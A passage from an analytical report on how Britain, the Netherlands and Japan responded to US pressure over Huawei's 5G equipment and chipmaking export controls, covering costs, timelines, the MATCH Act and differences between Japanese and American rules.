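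American lobbying may have contributed to the rebellion. The 42 American lawmakers addressed their letter to the Commons committees rather than ministers, and Cotton gave evidence to the Defence Committee. But many of the rebels had their own objections to China, and the available evidence does not show how much each factor contributed.

China's plan to impose a security law on Hong Kong, announced in late May, made the January policy harder to defend. The law took effect on 30 June. Dowden referred to it in his statement, but said the Huawei decision was about the security of the network in light of the sanctions. He also said that the National Security Council had looked at "wider geostrategic considerations" that morning, but did not say what they were. The NCSC regarded the American rule as a possible material change as soon as Washington announced it, a week before the Hong Kong plan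 became public. The security law therefore cannot be the reason the review began, though it may have made ministers more willing to accept a severe result.

The pandemic probably had a similar effect on opinion. Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, said in April that relations with China could not return to business as usual after the crisis. But neither Dowden nor the NCSC cited the pandemic as a reason for the ban, and in practice the pandemic slowed the replacement of equipment.

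Britain also faced pressure to keep Huawei. China's ambassador privately warned business leaders that dropping the company could undermine Chinese plans to build nuclear plants and a high-speed railway in Britain, according to press reports that the Defence Committee cited. HSBC, a British bank with a large business in China, warned Downing Street that the bank might face reprisals. The German foreign-policy analyst Thorsten Benner thought fear of Chinese retaliation had produced the January compromise. If he was right, ministers in July accepted the risk of retaliation that they had tried to avoid in January.

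### What the ban cost

Dowden put the total cost at up to £2 billion, with a delay to 5G of two to three years. Up to £1 billion and the first year of delay came from the January limits, which the government had chosen in defiance of Washington, so the July ban accounted for up to about £1 billion and one to two years. Later accounts often attribute all of this cost and delay to the July ban. Fortune (2024), for example, reported that the forced removal cost around £2 billion and delayed the rollout by two years.

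Other estimates vary widely, mainly because they measure different things.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, July 2020 | January limits | Up to £1 billion | 1 year |
| Government, July 2020 | Ban on new purchases | Up to £500 million more | 1 year more |
| Government, July 2020 | Removal by the end of 2027 | Hundreds of millions more | Some further delay |
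| Enders Analysis, February 2020 | Full ban, for BT, Vodafone and Three | About £1.5 billion | 18 to 24 months |
| BT, 2020 | BT's compliance with both decisions | About £500 million | 12 to 18 months |
| Vodafone, 2020 | Loss to the British economy from slower 5G | £4.5 to £6.8 billion | 18 to 24 months |

Vodafone's figure is the highest because it estimates the loss to the whole economy if 5G arrived late, based on the government's forecasts of the benefits. The government and Enders, a research company, apparently counted what operators would have to spend. The estimates could therefore all be roughly right, although Vodafone had an interest in making a ban look expensive. Ericsson, which stood to sell replacement equipment, reportedly dismissed the £2 billion figure as a myth.

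The government's cost estimates were not entirely consistent. Dowden had told the Defence Committee that the January limits would cost roughly £1.5 billion, about 50% more than the figure he gave the Commons. BT's estimate also raises some doubt about how much the July decision added to the cost. Huawei supplied about two thirds of BT's 4G radio network, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. Because early 5G equipment had to come from the same supplier as the 4G equipment beneath it, BT would have to replace both at most sites. Yet BT expected the £500 million it had already announced for the January limits to cover the extra work, now that it knew how long it would have.

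Howard Watson, a senior BT executive, later confirmed the £500 million figure, according to City A.M.'s *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*. Spread over five years, this is £100 million a year, or about 2% of the roughly £5 billion that BT now invests annually. In the decision rule, c was significant for Britain, but the long deadline made it much smaller than it would have been under the timetable American critics preferred.

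### Removing the equipment

The ban had no legal force until the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers the power to impose it. According to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022), they sent 35 operators a legal direction in October 2022 that barred them from installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks and confirmed the 2027 deadline. The direction also prohibited the use in 5G of any Huawei equipment bought after the original cut-off of 31 December 2020.

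Ministers extended two earlier deadlines because the pandemic and supply shortages had delayed some operators. The deadline for removing Huawei from the network core moved from January to the end of 2023, and companies got three more months to reduce its share of fibre access networks to 35%. The minister Chris Bryant (2024) told Parliament that by October 2024 only two deadlines remained, at the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. Bryant's Labour government had been elected that July, so the policy had survived a change of governing party as well as several prime ministers.

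BT's technology chief said in March 2026 that the company had removed all Huawei equipment from its 5G radio network and most of it from 4G, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). Progress elsewhere is harder to check. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, said in *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it held no list of breaches by the main operators. It collects information for the responsible minister, who decides whether each company has complied. Tarre's *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (2026) reported that some of the work had taken longer than the industry expected, and that one connectivity specialist blamed the work for London's poor 5G performance.

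Britain has largely ended up relying on two suppliers, as the NCSC originally feared. VodafoneThree, formed by the merger of two British mobile operators, split a £2 billion network contract between Ericsson and Nokia in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Vodafone Picks Ericsson, Nokia for £2 Billion Network Buildout* (2025). BT divides its 5G radio network equally between the same two companies. Samsung, which ministers had hoped would become a third supplier, is no longer in any operator's plans, and TelecomTV's *Samsung squeezed out of VodafoneThree's £2bn UK network refresh* described the market as increasingly a duopoly.

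### Threat, change of mind or lost option

Britain's own assessment of Huawei also changed, so the ban on new equipment does not look like a concession to a threat. The NCSC published its reasons and gave a plausible technical explanation of what had changed. The threats over intelligence sharing had been public for some time and had failed in January. The long deadline and the exception for fibre are also hard to explain if ministers mainly wanted to satisfy Washington.

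However, ministers seem to have been preparing for a ban before they had their advisers' conclusions. On 23 May, the day before the government announced the NCSC's review, the Financial Times reported that Britain was drawing up a three-year plan to remove Huawei from 5G. Gordon Corera, the BBC's security correspondent, suggested at the time that the review might give the government a way out of its earlier decision. This suggests that ministers were glad of a reason to change course, but it doesn't show whether they were more worried about Trump or their own MPs.

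The evidence of a change of mind is stronger for ministers and MPs than for the NCSC. The agency had assumed the worst about the Chinese state for 17 years and cited no new misconduct by Huawei. Ministers had always wanted Huawei's share to fall, as Morgan said in January. Between January and July they decided to set a date for removing Huawei completely, and Dowden said they did so because MPs wanted it. The removal order is therefore better evidence of parliamentary pressure than of American pressure.

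The most convincing explanation for the ban on purchases is that the United States removed most, if not all, of the option Britain had chosen. The January policy allowed Huawei equipment that British engineers could inspect and manage, and the American rule made it doubtful that Huawei could keep supplying such equipment. Britain still had some choice, because ministers could have let operators use up older stock, and other European governments faced the same rule without adopting the British timetable. Britain was unusually exposed because it had made Huawei's access depend on an inspection system that the rule disrupted.

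Washington tried for more than a year to persuade Britain to ban Huawei, and failed. It then issued a rule that limited what Huawei could build, and Britain announced a ban 60 days later. The Commerce Department presented the rule as a measure against Huawei's chip production, and none of the official documents shows that it was designed to influence Britain. Still, the rule partly bypassed Britain's consent, which mattered much less once the equipment Britain had agreed to accept was unlikely to remain available in a form it could check.

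The January refusal is therefore the better evidence of British independence. The government rejected a demand from its closest ally, despite an open threat to something it valued highly, because its own experts disagreed with American experts. But even without the chip rule, Parliament might well have forced Huawei out that year, because the security bill was due in the Commons within weeks and the rebels needed only 13 more votes.

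## Dutch controls on chipmaking machines, 2018 to 2026

The United States repeatedly asked the Netherlands to restrict what ASML, the country's most valuable listed company, could sell, whereas Britain's decision was about what its phone companies could buy. Between 2018 and 2025 the Dutch government restricted four groups of machines, each time after the United States had asked it to or had acted first. It has conceded less on the servicing of machines already in China, and in 2026 it has openly fought an American bill that would take the decision away from it.

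### The EUV licence

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials spent months trying to stop the sale. They looked for a way to block it themselves, but American content made up less than 25% of the machine's value, so the de minimis rule gave them no authority. They had to persuade the Dutch instead, and held at least four rounds of talks. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House on 18 July 2019, deputy national security adviser Charles Kupperman raised the sale with Dutch officials, and the Americans gave Rutte an intelligence report on what might follow if China obtained the technology.

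ASML's licence had run out on 30 June. Shortly after the visit, and roughly a year after the American campaign began, the government decided not to renew it. Ministers did not announce a ban, but ASML could not export the machine without a licence. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The decision did little harm at the time. ASML sold 26 EUV machines in 2019 and had more orders than it could fill, so it could give the Chinese customer's place in the queue to another buyer. China's ambassador warned that trade relations would suffer, but no serious retaliation followed.

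Washington also had more leverage than the de minimis calculation suggests. The 25% threshold limits American authority over a finished Dutch machine, but not over parts leaving the United States, and ASML builds the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. According to a 2021 account in the Wall Street Journal, Kupperman reminded Dutch diplomats that the machines could not work without American components, and that the White House could restrict their export to the Netherlands. It probably would not have done so, because the restriction would have badly hurt Intel and other American companies that wanted EUV machines. But the Dutch had so little to lose by complying that even an unlikely threat may have been enough.

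The Dutch also had worries of their own. In April 2019, two months before the licence ran out, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD named China as the biggest economic espionage threat to the country. The American intelligence report may have convinced Rutte, in which case his government changed its mind because of new information rather than giving in to a threat. The report is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how convincing it was. However, the Dutch government had approved the sale before Washington objected.

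### The immersion machines

The United States next targeted ASML's immersion DUV machines. Bloomberg reported in July 2022 that US officials were pressing the Dutch to stop selling them to China. In October the United States issued its first broad chip controls without waiting for its allies. One rule barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip factories in China, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving all Chinese customers. Its European staff could still serve them, so most of its Chinese business continued. In November American officials travelled to the Netherlands to ask for matching controls.

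The Dutch resisted fairly publicly for some weeks. Liesje Schreinemacher, the foreign trade minister, said the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one and would weigh its economic interests as well as its security. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, complained in December that his company had already sacrificed EUV sales, and that American makers of other chipmaking equipment had benefited. He said China accounted for about 15% of ASML's sales, against 25% and sometimes more than 30% for its American counterparts. Wennink had an obvious interest, but the comparison helps explain why Dutch ministers might have doubted that Washington was motivated purely by security.

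Rutte visited President Biden on 17 January 2023. Ten days later, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington but did not publish its terms. The Dutch public first learned the outline on 8 March, when Schreinemacher wrote to parliament that the government would control exports of the most advanced immersion machines. She wanted to keep Dutch technology out of undesirable uses such as weapons, prevent long-term strategic dependence on other countries, and preserve the Dutch lead in the field. She did not name China or ASML.

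The government published the regulation on 30 June. It took effect on 1 September, 217 days after the understanding and about 14 months after the first reports of American pressure. It requires a licence for exports to any country outside the European Union. Besides lithography machines, it covers some equipment for depositing very thin layers of material on wafers.

The Dutch required a licence for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or better. Overlay measures how accurately a machine lines up one exposure with another. It matters most to chipmakers without EUV machines, because they rely on repeated exposures and a small misalignment between them can ruin the pattern. ASML's NXT:2000i, at about 1.4 nanometres, needed a licence, but the older NXT:1980Di, at about 1.6, did not.

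The Netherlands had therefore agreed to much of what Washington wanted but kept an important machine out of the deal. It also gave ASML licences to keep delivering the newer machines until the end of 2023, which reduced the effect on customers who had already placed orders.

On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked one of those licences, which covered two of its newer models. The change affected a small number of Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had asked ASML to halt some of the planned deliveries, and that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had contacted the Dutch government about them. This is better evidence of US pressure than the regulation is, because the Dutch had already reviewed and approved these exports, and little about the machines or the customers could have changed in a few months.

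China's response also made compliance more burdensome. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch regulation appeared, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. Beijing did not link the requirement to the Netherlands and had at least as much reason to be angry with the United States, but many observers saw the measure as a response to all the chip controls together.

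### Who licenses the older machines

The United States soon extended its controls to machines the Dutch had not restricted. Its October 2023 rule set the de minimis threshold at zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nanometres, where the Dutch range ended, and up to 2.40. These included the NXT:1980Di and the older NXT:1970Ci. The rule gave the United States authority over the sale of these machines to advanced Chinese factories, however few American parts the machines contained.

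Washington bypassed the Dutch government, which had decided less than four months earlier that these machines could leave the country without a licence. The US rule overrode that decision for the customers Washington cared about most. Members of the Dutch parliament asked Schreinemacher whether the United States was right to impose the rule unilaterally. She had little room to respond because Rutte's government had collapsed in July and was only a caretaker until its successor took office a year later.

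In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had warned allies of harsher measures if ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced equipment. The officials threatened to use the foreign direct product rule, which would have covered far more of the two companies' machines. Seven weeks later, on 6 September, the new Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced that exports of the two older ASML machines would need a Dutch licence. The rule took effect the next day, 326 days after Washington published its own.

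Klever said she had made the decision for security reasons, because technological advances had increased the risks of exporting this equipment. ASML called the change technical. The company said it would now apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington and expected no effect on its finances.

If ASML was right, the change did little to help Chinese factories or hurt the United States. More importantly, by qualifying for the American exemption, the Dutch regained the power to decide on each sale. Their rule covered more customers than the American one, since it applied to everyone outside the EU and not just to advanced Chinese factories. But it only required a licence, so the Dutch could now approve a sale that American officials would have refused.

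The Dutch government does not publish its decisions on individual ASML exports in enough detail to show whether it has ever approved a sale against American advice. A record of such approvals would show that the power it recovered was real. The partial revocation a few months earlier suggests that Dutch officials would hesitate to use that power for customers Washington strongly objected to.

The 2024 rule both complied with US demands and kept formal control in Dutch hands. Washington had already imposed the restriction, which was worse for the Dutch than the same restriction under their own law, so they had almost nothing to gain by holding out. Their own rule also preserved powers that could matter later, such as the ability to relax the controls if relations with China improved. But that ability depends on an exemption in an American regulation, which Washington can rewrite.

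### Inspection equipment, servicing and Nexperia

The next Dutch extension came faster. On 2 December 2024 the United States widened its controls on chipmaking equipment and extended the foreign direct product rule to it, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. Six weeks later Klever announced that exports of more Dutch technology would need a licence, mainly equipment for measuring and inspecting chips during production. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 April 2025, 120 days after the American one. ASML again expected no additional effect on its business. Klever gave security as the reason, and the Dutch may well have supported the measure on its merits. But Washington could withdraw the exemption, which gave the Netherlands a strong incentive to keep its controls close to American ones.

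The Dutch were less willing to stop ASML from servicing machines its customers already owned. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates, and without them a factory gradually makes fewer usable chips. A servicing ban would therefore undo part of the benefit China gained by buying so many machines before the controls. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, travelled to the Netherlands in April 2024 to discuss it. In February 2025, according to Bloomberg, officials of the new Trump administration raised the subject again with the Dutch and the Japanese.

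The sale and maintenance of ASML's less advanced machines in China were still unresolved between the Dutch and US governments in June 2026, more than two years after Estevez's visit, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰正式加入美方主导的所谓“硅和平”机制* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. The Dutch have not publicly refused the US request outright, but they have left most of it unmet for longer than any earlier one.

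A ban on servicing Chinese customers' ASML machines could also do damage outside China by disrupting much of the world's chip output. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, compared this potential disruption with the shortage that followed a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars and other products. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips in 2025, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks.

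The Nexperia affair also involved American pressure, although it is hard to say how much. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, was on the US Entity List. On 29 September 2025 the United States widened the list in a way that would have covered Nexperia as a Wingtech subsidiary. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law to give himself power to block the company's decisions. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption from the list.

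Karremans denied acting for Washington. He said he feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. An Amsterdam court separately suspended the chief executive because it found enough reason to doubt the company's management, which supports Karremans's account. In November the minister suspended his order after talks with China. The United States had by then put its wider Entity List rule on hold. Dutch and American interests overlapped, and the American warning probably made the Dutch act sooner.

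### What compliance cost ASML

ASML's sales to China grew enormously while the Dutch government was restricting them. The figures up to 2024 come from the company's annual reports.

| Year | Total sales (€ billion) | Sales to China (€ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 2019 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 12% |
| 2020 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 17% |
| 2021 | 18.6 | 2.7 | 15% |
| 2022 | 21.2 | 2.9 | 14% |
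| 2023 | 27.6 | 7.3 | 26% |
| 2024 | 28.3 | 10.2 | 36% |
| 2025 | 32.7 | Roughly 10 to 11 | Nearly a third |
| 2026 (forecast) | – | – | About 20% |

The 2025 share comes from Stanciuc, who took it from Politico. ASML gave investors the forecast for 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

ASML's sales to China more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while the controls on immersion machines were being introduced. Chinese chipmakers had earlier ordered far more machines than ASML could deliver, and ASML caught up on those orders when customers elsewhere postponed theirs in 2023. Fear of further controls gave Chinese companies another reason to buy early. Much of what they bought was older equipment that needed no licence or that ASML could still sell to factories making simpler chips.

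ASML might have sold even more without the controls. In January 2024 the company estimated that the American and Dutch restrictions would affect 10% to 15% of its sales to China that year, measured against 2023. That comes to around €1 billion at most, or less than 4% of total sales. The cost of the EUV ban is harder to estimate, because China never became an EUV customer. It could be large over a decade, especially if Chinese companies that cannot buy from ASML build their own machines and later compete with it.

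The Dutch government's cost of complying, c, was fairly small in the first years and mostly lay in the future. The concessions of 2019 to 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how the Netherlands would respond to a demand that threatened a large part of ASML's current business.

### Pressure and shared concern

The order of events suggests that the Dutch acted under American pressure. In every case the American request or rule came before the Dutch rule, and the Dutch had usually taken a more relaxed view beforehand.

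| Machines or services | What the Dutch allowed before | American move | Dutch measure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Licensed a sale to China in 2018 | Campaign to stop the sale, from 2018 | Did not renew the licence in 2019 | About a year |
| Newer immersion machines | No licence needed | Pressure reported in July 2022 | Licence rule, September 2023 | About 14 months |
| Older immersion machines | Left out of the 2023 rule | US rule, October 2023 | Licence rule, September 2024 | 326 days |
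| Measuring and inspection equipment | No licence needed for some types | US rule, December 2024 | Licence rule, April 2025 | 120 days |
| Servicing in China | Largely continued | Requests from spring 2024 | No general ban | Unresolved |

The Dutch also completed each measure after 2022 faster than the one before. They may have become less willing to resist, but the later controls were easier to accept because they covered less business and had little effect on ASML. By 2024 officials could also extend an existing regulation instead of designing a new one, as they had to in 2022.

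There is reasonable evidence that the Dutch shared US concerns about China. The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, repeatedly warned about Chinese espionage, and in April 2023 it called China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security. ASML disclosed in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken confidential technical data. Dutch ministers had good reason to want some control over the technology even without US pressure.

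These worries explain why the government was willing to control exports, but not why it chose these machines at these times. Espionage is a stronger reason to protect designs and vet staff than to stop selling finished machines, particularly a model like the NXT:1980Di that Chinese factories already owned. ASML's managers grew openly sceptical that the American demands were about security. Christophe Fouquet, who succeeded Wennink in 2024, said in September of that year that the security case for the restrictions was getting harder to make and that he thought they were becoming more economically motivated.

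Dutch governments probably accepted the principle of controls for their own reasons but let Washington largely determine their scope and pace. Without the United States, the Netherlands would probably still have had some controls by 2025, but they would have come later and been narrower. This falls well short of independence, though the Dutch used the discretion they had to negotiate over the first immersion rule, limit it to newer machines, and resist US demands on servicing.

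### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 a group of Republican and Democratic senators introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware), which would replace this kind of bargaining with a deadline. According to Stanciuc, allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If an ally missed the deadline, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that ally's equipment itself. The bill would also cover more DUV machines than the existing rules and tighten the rules on machines already in China.

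Under present rules the Commerce Department can grant an exemption, delay a measure or narrow it in return for a concession, as it did when it spared the Dutch in December 2024. By making action mandatory, the bill would remove much of that discretion. An ally could no longer settle the matter with a friendly administration, and the probability of bypass, b, would be close to 1 once the 150 days ran out.

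The time limit is also short by Dutch standards. The Netherlands took 217 days to turn the January 2023 understanding into a rule in force, and 326 days to take back the licensing of the older machines. Only the minor April 2025 extension took less than 150 days.

The bill would also cost the Dutch far more than anything they had accepted before. Gore-Langton reported in June, citing the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, that the machines it targets account for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue in 2026. In October IO+ put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML might not lose all of this, since it could sell some of the machines elsewhere or get permission for some exports. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. ASML has a commercial interest in saying so, but the objection is a real one, because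 any control achieves less as Chinese alternatives improve.

### Lobbying against the bill

Dutch ministers began by arguing that the existing controls were enough. By late June 2026, cabinet members were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, met the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and members of Congress. As 凤凰网 reported, he said both countries shared the aim of keeping sensitive technology from leaking, but that parts of the bill would let the United States interfere in Dutch national security and Dutch companies' decisions. He argued that cooperation had to be voluntary and that the Netherlands could not accept compulsion.

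On the same trip, on 23 June, Sjoerdsma signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI to reduce reliance on China. The United States had launched it the previous December. The Dutch attended the launch but did not sign then. By June, Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were already members. The Dutch government said it had waited so that it could join with its European partners, and the European Commission signed the same day.

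Gore-Langton explained that the cabinet hoped to present itself as a reliable partner and so persuade Congress that a full ban was unnecessary. Joining the group was an easy way to do this, since membership did not oblige the Netherlands to adopt the MATCH Act's controls. The decision also fits Snyder's account of how states respond when they fear abandonment. But the Dutch did not yield on everything. In late May the government had blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company that runs the country's DigiD login system, because it feared that US law could be used to reach data held in the Netherlands.

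The signature did not stop the bill, and Dutch criticism became harsher. In November the foreign ministry told Politico that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went much too far and that the national interest was at stake, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). He also said the government was working closely with Brussels.

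Parliament then wrote directly to Congress, an unusual step. A broad majority had backed a motion asking American lawmakers not to pass the bill in its current form, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). In the letter, the committee on foreign trade recalled the long friendship between the two countries and warned that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion. The cabinet decided to send its own letter a day later. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extraordinarily unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. He said that several European countries had shown solidarity and that Europe should be able to decide its own economic future, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

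The Dutch have opposed this demand in public much more strongly than they did in 2022. The larger potential loss is an obvious explanation, and so is the form of the demand, which makes it hard for ministers to present compliance as their own decision. Domestic politics now also favours refusal, because a broad majority in parliament opposes the bill and a cabinet that adopted its terms would suffer political damage that Schreinemacher's largely avoided.

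But opposing a bill is much easier than refusing to comply with a law. So far the Dutch have risked little more than some goodwill in Washington. If the bill passes, they will have to either keep control of licensing by adopting controls they have called coercive, or let the Commerce Department regulate ASML directly.

Under the decision rule, that choice could be close. Suppose, as before, that the controls would cost the Netherlands 10 under its own law and 16 under American law, and that b is now 0.95. Refusal would then cost 15.2 on average, so complying would leave the Dutch 5.2 better off, even without any threat of punishment. They would refuse only if complying would lose the government more than 5.2 in domestic support and reputation. In 2024 the Dutch accepted a similar bargain over two older machines. Complying would do more political damage now, but being able to decide which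 Chinese customers ASML can still serve is also worth more.

### The defence bill

The MATCH Act had cleared a committee by June, but neither chamber had passed it. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A measure in that bill does not need its own floor vote, and few lawmakers would reject the whole bill over export controls. Support for tighter controls also grew in November after reports of a suspected Chinese espionage case with links to Nvidia, the American AI chipmaker. The Dutch did nothing to cause that growth in support, which shows how little control an ally has over the politics behind a demand.

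On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his first public support to a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott had agreed to attach three bills, including the MATCH Act, to the defense bill, that House and Senate leaders had already accepted them, and that his was the last approval needed.

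Negotiators had softened the section on servicing. The earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the new one would require it to get American permission. That could save a good deal of the company's business, depending on how many licences Washington granted. It is unclear whether Dutch lobbying produced the change, because American chipmakers and other companies also had reasons to fear a disruption of global supply. The new wording is hardly better for Dutch independence, since American officials would decide what a Dutch company could repair.

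By early December Congress had not passed the defence bill and could still drop provisions from it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure on AI chips removed from that year's bill. The Dutch government evidently still hoped for a similar outcome. On 7 December The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) described Sjoerdsma's trip to Washington that week as a last-minute effort to prevent the new restrictions.

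## Japan's 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment

Japan and the Netherlands reached understandings with Washington on the same day in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect 177 days later, 40 days before the Dutch ones. They covered a wider range of machines than the Dutch controls, and in lithography they went further than the first Dutch rule. But Japanese ministers denied following the United States, and officials left out several of the provisions that gave the American controls their reach.

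### The 23 items

The Japanese trade ministry, METI, published a draft of the controls on 31 March 2023, issued the final version on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July. Chipmaking equipment was already a controlled category under Japan's foreign trade law, so the ministry only had to amend the ordinance that lists the technical details. The change raised the number of controlled equipment types from 10 to 33, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023). It also covered technology for making and using the machines.

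Baker McKenzie's *Japan announces amendment of export control regulations on additional semiconductor-related items* (2023) sorted the new items by production step.

| Production step | New items | What the equipment is for |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Laying thin films of material on the wafer |
| Lithography | 4 | Printing the pattern, and related tasks |
| Etching | 3 | Removing material to form the chip's structures |
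| Cleaning | 3 | Removing impurities and residues |
| Annealing | 1 | Treating the wafer with heat |
| Inspection | 1 | Checking the masks that carry the pattern in EUV machines |

Most items have a technical threshold. For lithography machines that use light of 193 nanometres or more, the exporter multiplies the wavelength by 0.25 and divides by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The machine needs a licence if the result is 45 or less. A typical immersion machine, which has a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, uses 193-nanometre light and has an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36. A good machine without the water layer has an aperture of about 0.93 at the same wavelength, which gives about 52, so it needs no licence under this item.

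Japan controlled immersion lithography machines in general, while the Dutch at first controlled only the more accurate ones. Because Japan had already listed these machines, Nikon's were exempt from the US zero de minimis threshold that later applied to ASML's older models. The stricter controls cost Japan less than they would have cost the Netherlands, because Nikon sells far fewer of these machines than ASML.

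Exporters need a licence for every destination, but the procedure varies. For 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, they can use bulk licences that cover many shipments. About 160 other destinations, including China, face stricter procedures, according to Toh and Ogura's *Japan joins the US and Europe in chipmaking curbs on China*. A company selling to China needs either a licence for each export or a narrower bulk licence for a regular customer.

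The ordinance does not name China. In Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China*, one ministry official said that Japan could not sanction a country unless that country was involved in a conflict, and that controlling the item was enough. Another official feared that singling out China would provoke retaliation, such as a ban on Japanese electric cars. The American announcement of October 2022 had mentioned China 20 times. Japan used country groups to put Chinese buyers under closer review without publicly accusing China.

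### How closely Japan copied the United States

The Japanese and American rules overlap most in the machines they cover. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023) described the Japanese list as broader than expected and similar in scope to the American curbs. The list included etching machines that can make chips of the 14- and 16-nanometre generations or better, roughly where the American rules begin for logic chips. Japan's list also influenced American plans. In July 2023 Reuters reported that the Biden administration was preparing to update its own rules, partly to align them with the broader Japanese list.

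Beyond the list of machines, the differences are large.

| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Named target | China | None |
| Goods | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| End use | Covers unlisted goods bound for advanced chip factories | No special rule for such factories |
| Licence decisions | Presumption of denial | Approval where possible |
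| Re-exports from other countries | Controlled | Not controlled |
| Nationals working abroad | Restricted | Not restricted |

Under the American end-use rule, even an ordinary pump can need a licence if the exporter knows it is going to an advanced Chinese chip factory. A Japanese exporter mainly has to check whether a machine matches a description on the list. Japan also has a general "catch-all" control for unlisted goods, as Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* notes, but METI did not write one specifically for chip factories. An advanced factory in China could therefore still buy many unlisted Japanese machines.

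CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* identified two further gaps. When a Japanese company lawfully exports a machine, Japanese law does not cover the buyer's re-export of it to another country. METI can ask the exporter to agree to report such transfers, but cannot punish it for breaking that agreement. Japan also does not stop its citizens living abroad from working for Chinese chipmakers, and would have to amend its foreign trade law to do so.

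Neither gap is strong evidence that Japan was resisting the United States, because both existed before the American request. Japan only declined to change its law to close them. The United States can also close part of the first gap itself. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Japan and the Netherlands have implicitly accepted that the United States may use the foreign direct product rule to stop smuggling through other countries.

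Japan's approach to licences is better evidence of a choice. METI needed no new law to adopt a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse licences by default, but a Japanese official told Reuters that the ministry would allow exports whenever possible. The equipment list can fairly be called "US-style", but the term is misleading for most of the rest of the policy.

### Official reasons and American lobbying

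Yasutoshi Nishimura, the trade minister, said the controls would stop other countries from using advanced chipmaking equipment for military purposes. He said they did not target any one country, were not a ban and were not coordinated with the United States. The government maintained that it was not aligning itself with the American measures and that its package had different contents.

His fuller explanation was more compatible with outside influence. According to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that specialises in export controls, he said the ministry had taken account of other countries' latest controls and wanted to supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement. The summary also notes that Japan had exchanged views with its allies before announcing the measure.

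Other evidence makes the denial of coordination hard to accept. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Spokesman-Review, described months of American lobbying, and a source told CNN that Japan had joined three-way talks with the Americans and the Dutch. On 14 February, 18 days after the January understanding, Nishimura said that Japan had not decided to strengthen its controls, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). By the end of that month, the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) had already described a plan to amend the ordinance in the spring without naming China.

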